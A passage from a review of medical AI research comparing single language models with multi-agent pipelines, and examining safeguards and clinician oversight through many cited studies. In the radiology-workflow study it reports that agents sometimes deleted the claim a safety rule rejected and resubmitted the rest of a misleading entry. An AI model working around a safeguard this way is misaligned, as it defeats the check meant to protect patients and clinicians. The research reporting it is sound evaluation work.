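Here p_C is the probability when the model sees only the claim, p_R when it also has the retrieved text, and p_G when it has evidence known to be relevant. If these are 40%, 50% and 80%, the search has provided a quarter of the possible benefit. A negative result means that the retrieved text made the true verdict seem less likely. The measure applies only where the relevant evidence helps, meaning that p_G is higher than p_C.

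### Machine-checkable steps inside one model

A designer can also make the decider follow a strict procedure instead of adding a reviewer. Liu, Qi and colleagues tested this in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) on traditional Chinese medicine, whose practitioners assign patients to patterns of illness called syndromes. The test measures agreement with expert practitioners, not whether the practitioners' diagnoses are medically valid.

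The model marks each piece of evidence as supporting, opposing or irrelevant to each possible syndrome. It keeps a syndrome if more evidence supports it than opposes it and the key evidence supports it. If it rules out fewer than half of the syndromes, it must re-examine the evidence before reaching a conclusion. It writes the answer on one line in a fixed format that a program can read. In the tested version, the model assigned and counted the marks itself, so the procedure made its reasoning easier to inspect but didn't provide an independent judgement.

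The procedure mainly helped models that had trouble finishing an answer. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.289 to 0.556 out of 1, but without it the model had given no readable answer in 61.5% of cases. On the 43 cases that the model always answered, the procedure lowered its score from 0.866 to 0.781. Qwen3-32B always gave a readable answer, and its score fell from 0.551 to 0.464. The procedure also made Kimi K3 more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 0.218 to 0.007.

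DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a higher output limit with the procedure than without it, which could explain some of its gain. However, the gain persisted in cases that finished before using any of the extra output allowance.

With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the table of evidence had no measurable benefit, and removing all the supplied medical knowledge left the scores almost unchanged. That knowledge included a guide based on insomnia cases, which the system loaded for every patient, whatever their illness. For a child with inflamed kidneys, the model chose an insomnia syndrome that wasn't among the options. The myeloma library may have helped partly because its modules suited the disease and the questions.

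Liu, Qi and colleagues also coded safety rules for prescriptions, including dose limits for 15 toxic herbs and a list of 14 herbs to avoid in pregnancy. In software tests, these rules flagged a 50 g dose of ephedra and blocked safflower for a pregnant patient. The benchmark ended before the prescribing stage, so it doesn't show how many dangerous prescriptions the rules would stop.

A technical report that the paper cites gives better evidence for bringing in outside information. In it, one model tried to persuade another to change its answer. The second model made no harmful changes when a checker supplied the source evidence again, but still made them in up to 54.4% of cases when the checker only stated the right answer.

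### Searching the web for withdrawn drugs

A model's training data can be out of date, so a reviewer agent may miss that a regulator has withdrawn a drug. *Trust but Verify* tests web search as a remedy. One model fills all five roles. A router sends ordinary conversation to a chat agent and medical questions to a clinical agent. An extractor then picks out the drug and the condition, and an auditor searches the web for bans, withdrawals and safety alerts. If the auditor finds one, it has the clinical agent try again without the drug, up to three times. The clinical agent can also reply that there is no safe option.

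The researchers wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose traditional answer is a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given a black box warning. The table shows how often each model still made an unsafe recommendation.

| Model | One prompt | Five roles and web search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 99.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 35.9% |
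| Falcon-3-7B | 99.0% | 35.9% |

The average fell from 96% to 38%. The researchers introduced the auditor role and the search together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. They also changed the instructions. With the single prompt, the model had to finish by naming an option, while the full system could refuse. A fair comparison would give the search results to a single model that could also refuse, and would separately test an auditor without a search.

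Limited evidence suggests that both parts matter. In a few examples, commercial models with web access still recommended withdrawn drugs, and one did so after finding that the drug was no longer on the market, so search alone was evidently not enough. *RW-Post* (2025), which tested a fact-checking system outside medicine, found that removing text search lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 37.3%, while removing the planning agent lowered it only to 52.7%.

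The test also can't measure how often the auditor rejects a safe drug, because none of the questions has a safe drug as its expected answer. A system that refused every question would have an error rate of zero. Some refusals may also be mistaken, since doctors can still prescribe a drug that carries a black box warning, which is a prominent safety warning.

### A false statement in a genuine document

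Checks on sources usually establish where a statement came from, not whether it is true. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in a simulated hospital record system. Six models wrote entries such as cancer-meeting drafts and summaries of who had been told about a finding. In 43 of the 91 case versions, an outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

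Each model worked through every version under three conditions. The first had only basic permissions and system checks. The second added 11 coded rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report existed and was current. The third also had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, check each entry against the documents available to the agent.

Serious errors occurred in 19.4% of attempts with basic permissions, 16.7% with the rules and 13.2% with both the rules and the checker. The drop from the rules alone could be due to chance. Adding the checker lowered the rate by a further 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3), even though it had no documents that the agent lacked. A second reading can therefore help without new information, at least when the checker has the original documents rather than a summary.

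Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of attempts involving a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read the document, and 58% of their seriously wrong written statements cited it as the source. A genuine letter about the right patient can satisfy every rule about sources and still name the wrong lung. Replacing the checker with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't reduce errors further for the two agents the researchers tested with it.

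The safeguards also blocked many correct actions. With both in place, 404 of 595 blocks (68%) were unnecessary. The agents could revise their work, so the blocks didn't noticeably reduce the number of tasks they completed correctly, but in a hospital each block could cause a delay or take up a clinician's time. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the claim that the rule had rejected and resubmitted the rest of the misleading entry.

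## Whole pipelines compared with a single model

Eminovic and colleagues could measure what their checker contributed because they added it to an otherwise unchanged system. Most published comparisons report only one score for a complete pipeline and one for a single model. A hospital can use those scores to choose between the two, but a designer can't use them to work out which parts of the pipeline help. For example, if detailed instructions added twelve points and the reviewer took away two, the pipeline would score ten points higher than the single model, and the designer couldn't tell from the two scores that removing the reviewer would improve it.

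The result also depends on the single model's prompt and tools. A model with a short prompt and no tools is easy to beat, and some of the largest published gains shrink when the single model gets better instructions.

### A panel that decides what to ask

The best-known favourable result comes from Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). *Science* published a later version on 22 October 2026. The study describes MAI-DxO, a system that works towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests. Most medical AI instead receives the symptoms, laboratory results and scans all at once (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026), so it never has to decide what to find out next.

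To test this skill, Nori and colleagues built a benchmark called SDBench from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils. The system can then question the patient, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and reveals a finding only if the system requests it. If the published case doesn't include a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

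One model plays all five members of the MAI-DxO panel:

- Dr Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- Dr Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and suggests tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
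- Dr Checklist makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The challenger and the checklist agent both review before the panel acts, so a good objection can lead to a new test and new information about the patient. RiskAgent's reviewer can only have another agent reread the same record.

### MAI-DxO against the model it runs on

The table gives the 2025 results with OpenAI's o3 model. A second copy of o3 compared each diagnosis with the published one and counted it as right if the patient's treatment would have stayed largely the same. The costs are estimates based on American prices, with $300 for each doctor's visit plus the price of the tests. Running the model cost about 15 cents per case.

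| Who made the diagnosis | Right | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| Physicians (56 of the cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |

Without a budget, the panel solved about ten more cases than o3 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The 40% fall in cost was statistically significant. The accuracy gain from combining several panels was also significant, but that version made several attempts at each case and o3 made only one. A fairer test would also combine several attempts by o3.

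One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison available in the hospital. When the panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed this, at a total cost of $795.

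However, o3 had different instructions when it worked alone. It was told to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost, whereas one panel member's only job was to save money. Prompting o3 alone to list its hypotheses, look for contrary evidence and avoid wasteful tests might achieve much of the same saving. The versions of MAI-DxO in the table don't show whether it would, or what the challenger or the checklist agent contributed, because they change the budget and the number of panels but keep the same basic structure.

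The *Science* version used newer models. A Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), gives results for the same models with and without the panel. The last column is the share of each model's errors that disappeared with the panel.

| Model and cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
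| Gemini 2.5 Flash, difficult cases | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 42% |
| GPT-5, difficult cases | 78.9% | about 83% | about 19% |
| GPT-5.5, difficult cases | 72% | nearly 87% | about 53% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% | none |

With GPT-5, the panel also cut the cost of a difficult case from about $8,400 to about $5,400. SDBench's costs are for visits and tests, although Сизов describes these figures as the cost of running the AI. The emergency cases are a second, more ordinary set. Blanco (2026), in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, says they come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of emergency department records. On those cases, the panel made little difference to accuracy or cost with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

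Surprisingly, GPT-5.5, the newer model, did worse than GPT-5 when each worked alone on the difficult cases. The short prompt may suit GPT-5.5 less well, in which case part of its 15-point gain comes from replacing a poor prompt. Running each model alone with several prompts would test this.

### The physicians' conditions

The headlines about MAI-DxO compare it with doctors, and that comparison depends heavily on the conditions the doctors worked under. In the 2025 study, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked alone through a text chat. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the original cases are online. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case, and the best of them got 41% right.

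In the *Science* version, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). If the two groups were otherwise comparable, references raised the physicians' accuracy by 14 percentage points, more than three times what the panel added to GPT-5. On the emergency cases, the physicians scored 47% and MAI-DxO scored 80%.

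None of these comparisons included specialists or teams, although a generalist would normally refer such difficult cases to a specialist. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, more than twice the accuracy of the physicians with references. Most of the lead over doctors therefore comes from the underlying model, so it is weak evidence for dividing the work among agents.

The 304 difficult cases also include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have. A challenger that keeps proposing new tests is useful when every patient has an obscure illness, but in an ordinary clinic it might send healthy people for scans. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare MAI-DxO's assessments with doctors'. Patients will interact with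 the system as well as receiving normal care.

### Hard exam questions and the choice of baseline

A model can also be trained to reason at length before it answers, which may make a panel of agents unnecessary. In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one approach can replace the other or whether their benefits add up. They took 862 multiple-choice questions from existing medical datasets, keeping only those that fewer than half of the tested models answered correctly. They then tried several ways of using each model.

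The table shows average accuracy across nine sets of these questions. Self-Refine is a form of self-review, and MedAgents and MDAgents are the two specialist panels described earlier. Of the four models, only o1-mini and o3-mini are trained to reason before answering.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Self-Refine | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9% | 19.7% | 20.8% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
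| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 26.2% | 27.3% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| o1-mini | 25.4% | 28.2% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 26.0% |
| o3-mini | 28.0% | 33.0% | 32.7% | 32.4% | 35.2% |

The two panels, MedAgents and MDAgents, both beat a direct answer with all four models. But a single model that reasons step by step beats MedAgents with all four and MDAgents with three. Shao and colleagues conclude that agents and trained reasoning complement each other because the best result came from o3-mini with MDAgents.

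Even in the best case, MDAgents scored only 2.2 points higher than o3-mini did when told to reason step by step. That instruction alone raised o3-mini's score by 5.0 points over answering directly. More than half of that gain came from one set of questions, MMLU-Pro, on which the instruction raised accuracy from 15.0% to 40.3%. Because o3-mini was already trained to reason, a jump that large suggests that something other than poor medical reasoning caused the low score on direct answers.

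Shao and colleagues' choice of questions probably makes direct answers look worse than they are. Answering directly, GPT-4o got 8.8% of the hard questions about research abstracts right, but these have three options, so guessing would score about 33%. If the models' direct answers helped decide which questions counted as hard, the benchmark contains many questions that those models had already got wrong, and almost any method that changes the answers will get some of them right. Step-by-step reasoning is a fairer baseline, although the same problem may affect it to a lesser degree.

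A panel may not need separate agents either. In Multi-Persona, one model takes on several points of view within a single exchange. Multi-Persona scored 34.5% with o3-mini, nearly as much as MDAgents, and did better than MDAgents with the other three models. Changing the model mattered more than changing the method. GPT-4o's best score was 29.8%, with a method that automatically searches for a good sequence of steps, while o3-mini scored 33.0% when simply told to think step by step.

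### What the extra computation buys

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy, token use and time. It compared Meta's Llama-4 alone with OpenManus, an open-source agent system that ran on Llama-4 and could browse the web, write and run code, and edit files. In the simulated consultations in the table, the model must question a patient played by another model and reach a diagnosis within 20 exchanges. The exam questions are the 862 in MedicalAgentsBench.

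| Task and system | Right | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations, Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32.2 |
| Consultations, OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| Consultations, OpenManus adapted for medicine | 60.3% | 168,957 | 68.9 |
| Exam questions, Llama-4 alone | 23.2% | 276 | 0.08 |
| Exam questions, OpenManus | 30.3% | 29,150 | 20.0 |
| Exam questions, GPT-4.1 alone | 28.8% | 274 | not measured |

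The original OpenManus did slightly worse than Llama-4 in the consultations. After the researchers told it to act as a physician's assistant and encouraged it to use its tools, it scored 8.9 points higher than Llama-4, but the difference was not statistically significant. The adapted system used almost 12 times as many tokens. The researchers didn't test Llama-4 alone with the new instructions, so some of the improvement may come from the wording.

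On consultations based on hospital records, the best version of OpenManus scored 28.0%. The paper gives Llama-4's score as 21.0% in one place and 24.0% in another. The difference between OpenManus and Llama-4 wasn't statistically significant here either.

The significant gain on the exam questions is the agents' clearest success in this study, but GPT-4.1 did about as well in a single call, using less than a hundredth of the tokens. A hospital with Llama-4 could build an agent system around it or switch to a better model, which here would have been far cheaper to run.

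The plain agent system was less accurate than a single model on cases with medical images. When the models had to request an image during the consultation, Llama-4 alone was right in 30.0% of cases and the original OpenManus in 17.5%, although OpenManus used almost 13 times as many tokens. Adding a tool for reading medical images raised OpenManus's accuracy to 29.2%, about the same as Llama-4 alone.

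The same study tested Manus, a commercial system whose planner, executor and verifier make it the closest of these systems to RiskAgent. Manus scored 16.1% on the exam questions, lower than Llama-4 alone. The study has no result for Manus's underlying model alone, so this score doesn't prove that a verifier is useless.

Some single models failed for reasons that had little to do with medicine. In consultations with images provided at the start, GPT-4.1 reached no diagnosis in 93.3% of cases before it ran out of exchanges. It was right in about half of the cases it finished. An agent system that forced GPT-4.1 to commit to an answer could therefore show a large gain in accuracy without improving its clinical judgement.

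The safeguards built into the agent systems removed 89.9% of hallucinations (invented statements), but hallucinations remained common. A pipeline can remove most of its hallucinations and still leave as many as a single model if it produces more of them in the first place. For example, a pipeline that makes ten false statements per case and removes nine leaves the doctor with one, the same number as a single model that makes one and removes none.

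Whether the extra computation is worth its cost depends on what it replaces. In the consultations, the adapted OpenManus took 37 seconds longer than Llama-4, which hardly matters to a doctor who will wait an hour for a blood test. MAI-DxO's computing costs are trivial beside the price of a scan, so avoiding one unnecessary scan saves far more than the panel costs to run. But a system that reads thousands of records overnight makes no such saving to offset the cost of a hundredfold increase in tokens.

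### Giving one agent eighty tasks

The most striking result in favour of splitting the work comes from *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI systems on batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks. The tasks were to find research abstracts, extract details from hospital discharge notes, and calculate drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker agent with one tool and then merged the answers.

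As the number of tasks rose from five to eighty, accuracy across four models fell from 73.1% to 16.6% with a single agent and from 90.6% to 65.3% with separate workers. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four, scored 96% under both arrangements at five tasks. At eighty, it scored 91.4% with separate workers and 33.9% as a single agent.

Splitting the work also saved computation, unlike in the OpenManus experiments. With eighty tasks, GPT-4.1-mini used about 60,000 tokens with separate workers and 3.9 million as a single agent. At each step, the single agent had to process a growing history of other tasks, while a worker processed only its own. The orchestrator and its workers took three times as long as the single agent for five tasks, but for eighty tasks the single agent took 2.7 times as long as they did. These ratios are more useful than the paper's absolute times, which would mean that the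 orchestrator and its workers needed more than 36 hours for eighty short tasks.

The experiment by Klang and colleagues shows that a model should not have to work on one task with 79 unrelated ones in the same conversation. It does not show whether the model also needs an orchestrator, let alone a reviewer, although they take their findings as evidence that teams of agents are reliable under clinical workloads. Few designers would put eighty unrelated tasks in one conversation. The obvious alternative is to use a few lines of ordinary code to give one agent the tasks one at a time and clear its history in between, which is nearly what the workers did.

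The workers' accuracy also fell as batches grew, even though each worker still handled only one task. The extra errors may have arisen when the orchestrator chose tools for more tasks or merged more answers, which would make the orchestrator a new point of failure. The single agent's accuracy collapsed partly because many large batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen3-8B ended without an answer that the scoring program could read.

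None of the tasks required clinical judgement, and each had one exact answer. They resemble the executor's work in RiskAgent more than the decider's. For a hospital that wants a DECAF score for every patient admitted with COPD, the result is a good reason to process each patient separately, but it doesn't show that two agents will read one patient's record better than a single agent will.

### Weak models or divisible tasks

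One explanation for these mixed results is that pipelines mainly help weak models. Nori and colleagues found that MAI-DxO gave weaker models larger gains, and suggest that it supplies a structure they can't maintain by themselves, such as an explicit list of possible diagnoses. They also point out that gains naturally shrink as accuracy nears its maximum. That can't be the whole explanation for the later results, because the panel removed about 42% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors but only about 19% of GPT-5's, and the two shares would match if having fewer errors to correct were the only reason for the smaller gains.

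Other results don't fit this explanation. The panel removed about half of GPT-5.5's errors on the same difficult cases. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, MDAgents lowered the step-by-step accuracy of the three weaker models by 2.0 to 2.5 points but raised the accuracy of o3-mini, the strongest model. A weak model may be unable to play a specialist well enough to be useful, or to recognise the best opinion when combining several.

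Self-Refine, the method closest to a review step, showed the opposite pattern. It raised the step-by-step accuracy of the three weaker models by about one point each and lowered o3-mini's by 0.3 points. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a decider with fewer errors has less to gain from review and more to lose. But the differences are too small to help much in choosing a system.

A second explanation is that pipelines help most when a task is long and easy to divide. Klang and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1-mini are the clearest evidence, because the model stayed the same and only the number of tasks changed. Splitting the work made no difference with five tasks but a 57.5-point difference with eighty.

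The difference between MAI-DxO's results on its two sets of cases suggests the same conclusion. GPT-5.5 alone got about 15% of the emergency cases wrong, which left room for improvement, but the panel did not clearly do better. A panel may help more on the difficult cases because they require a long series of decisions about what to ask and which test to order, and an early mistake misdirects the rest of the investigation. But these cases also involve rarer diseases, so their length may not be the reason. Testing weak and strong models on short and long versions of the same cases would separate the two explanations.

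The second explanation fits the present evidence better, since it accounts for large gains even in strong models and for the small or negative effects on most exam questions. It also fits MedAgentAudit's uneven results, because the panels in that study discussed single questions with little work to divide. Calculating a DECAF score for the woman with COPD is also a short task, with five values to find in one record. A capable model with the right calculator may do it as well alone, unless her record is so long that finding the old letter becomes a separate task.

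## Clinicians as the final reviewers

Designers usually expect a doctor to check the DECAF score for the woman with COPD, whether a pipeline or a single model calculates it. Unlike a reviewer agent, a doctor can examine the patient and ask her about past heart trouble. But doctors are short of time, and they have little reason to look closely when the system is usually right.

### Automation bias

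Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied it in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed it to limited attention, and people skip the check most often when they have a lot to think about.

The 2025 randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model.

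Physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, according to the newsletter AI-Rx, and those given flawed advice scored 14 points lower. Their accuracy on the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. AI-Rx calls this the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had AI. Some of the gap may exist because the error-free advice improved scores, rather than because the flawed advice reduced them, and only a group working without AI could separate the two effects.

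Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from being misled by AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### Citations that support a wrong answer

Many systems show their sources so that a doctor can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

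The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of 215 wrong answers (a repair rate of 51%) and changed 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones (a damage rate of 4.4%). At these rates, the break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 92%, well above the physicians' unaided accuracy.

The average conceals a large difference between answers that seemed well supported and those that didn't.

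| Situation | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians usually resisted wrong answers that had no apparent support, but often accepted those that came with a convincing source. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the physicians rated the sources after reading CORA's answer, so some may have found a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Randomly attaching good and bad citations to the same wrong answers would show whether better citations make physicians more likely to accept them.

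For the woman with COPD, a system could cite today's normal heart tracing to support "atrial fibrillation: no". The citation is genuine and relevant, but it doesn't establish the answer because the score also counts past episodes.

### Doctors who leave out good advice

A doctor can also make an answer worse by ignoring the AI when it is right. Wu and colleagues measured this in a randomised study with cases from the NOHARM benchmark. In the study, 101 American physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked.

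Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, whether through the chat window or tools they chose themselves. Not all of them used it, and scores differed more between those who did and those who didn't. This second comparison isn't randomised, though, and physicians may have turned to AI on particular kinds of cases. Those who used the chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

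Even with GPT-5.4's help, the physicians scored below leading models working alone. One reason, based on the transcripts, is that physicians often left appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

To see why, suppose again that the man with atrial fibrillation needs an anticoagulant, a kidney test and a follow-up appointment, weighted 24, 8 and 1. GPT-5.4 suggests the anticoagulant, the appointment and a needless scan, also weighted 1. The physician thinks of the kidney test and the appointment.

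| Plan | Weight of appropriate actions included | Weight of inappropriate actions included | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 9 of 33 | 0 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 of 33 | 1 | 85% |
| Both combined | 33 of 33 | 1 | 99% |

Each plan omits something the other includes, so combining them fills the gaps but adds one unnecessary scan. Combining the plans works because most serious errors on NOHARM are omissions. If the physician had also proposed a dangerous drug with a weight of 24, the combined plan would score 73%, lower than GPT-5.4's plan alone.

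The result is calculated, since no physician wrote a combined plan. It also compares the combination with GPT-5.4's replies in short chats, not with its answer to the full question. Physicians may have omitted some steps deliberately, or because the steps were routine and they would take them without writing them down.

Other trials also find that adding a doctor doesn't automatically improve on the AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly beat AI alone.

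### Live supervision in a primary care clinic

Studies that use written cases don't involve patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked questions, summarised its understanding for the patient to correct, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment.

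A physician watched every chat live over a video call with a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if any of these occurred:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others
- significant emotional distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The clinician who would see the patient then received the transcript and a summary.

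None of the 100 chats met the criteria for stopping, though the true rate of chats that would meet them could still be as high as about 3.6%. Supervisors commented in three cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was in the future. The study excluded pregnant patients, those with mental health complaints, and anyone the clinic had judged to need emergency care, so it provides little evidence about the conversations most likely to go wrong.

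AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its top suggestion was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The accuracy figures may be too high, because in 52 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinicians who made many of these diagnoses had been sent AMIE's list.

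The planned second check often didn't happen. In 16 of the 60 surveys (27%) that clinicians returned about their appointments, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. Staff had to email these documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, staff sent the documents to the trainee but not to the senior doctor supervising the visit.

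In the other 44 surveys, clinicians called the material helpful in 75% and somewhat harmful in one. The live supervisors were much more dependable reviewers because they attended every chat, but a clinic that needs a physician to watch each conversation saves little physician time. Most hospitals would probably rely on the later reading instead, which clinicians had not done in more than a quarter of the surveys.

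### Errors that doctors and an agent share

Even a doctor who reads everything may reach the same wrong conclusion as the agent. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that diagnoses emergency patients, chooses treatments and predicts deaths. Its model gives a probability for each option on a list, such as the tests it could order, but doesn't write out its reasoning. Ordinary code then acts on those probabilities by fixed rules.

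Three intensive-care clinicians assessed the agent's predictions of death in 72 cases. They first made their own predictions with access to every record, a median of 124 per case. Then they reviewed the work of the agent, which had used about half of the records. The agent had read 92.8% of the available records that the clinicians called essential, and in 196 of 216 reviews (91%) they found that it had missed no essential record.

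The agent predicted whether patients would die within 90 days about as accurately as the three clinicians did. But in 20 of the 33 cases the agent got wrong, at least two of the clinicians were wrong too. A majority vote of these clinicians, working independently, could therefore have corrected at most 13 of the agent's errors.

The clinicians rated the agent's prediction as at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews (84%) and rejected it in the other 34. The 90-day prediction was wrong in 99 of the reviewed cases, counting a case once for each review, so the clinicians must have accepted the agent's prediction in at least 65 of those 99 reviews.

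The doctors may have reviewed well. A patient with a low risk of death can still die, and a sensible forecast of survival then counts as an error, whoever made it. Bao and colleagues also chose the cases so that the agent was wrong in 46% of them, against 26% in the full data. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a doctor's approval as proof that a prediction is right.

Decision2Care can also choose which diagnoses a doctor should check. In a test on 546 emergency admissions, it flagged 277 for review, and these included 67 of its 71 errors. A doctor reviewing the flagged cases would find an error in about one in four, compared with one in eight if they reviewed every case. The higher rate might help doctors stay alert, although nobody has tested this with them.

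The four errors it didn't flag show how a log of the agent's work can help afterwards. In each, the agent's confidence jumped after a single imaging report, from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When the researchers removed that report and repeated the diagnosis, the agent diagnosed three of the four correctly. The fourth patient had pancreatitis, but an ultrasound report suggested an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent had never ordered the blood test for pancreatic enzymes.

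### When AI reviews the doctor

The roles can also be reversed, with the clinician deciding and the AI reviewing. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. As an officer fills in the record, GPT-4o checks each part in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern. The officer can choose whether to open a yellow warning, but a red one appears on screen and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing. The officer can still reject the advice.

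Penda first considered checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Officers used an earlier version of the tool, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 48% with it and 55% without.

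In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the study's researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The physicians judged care from the notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later measured patient outcomes more carefully in a randomised trial at Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

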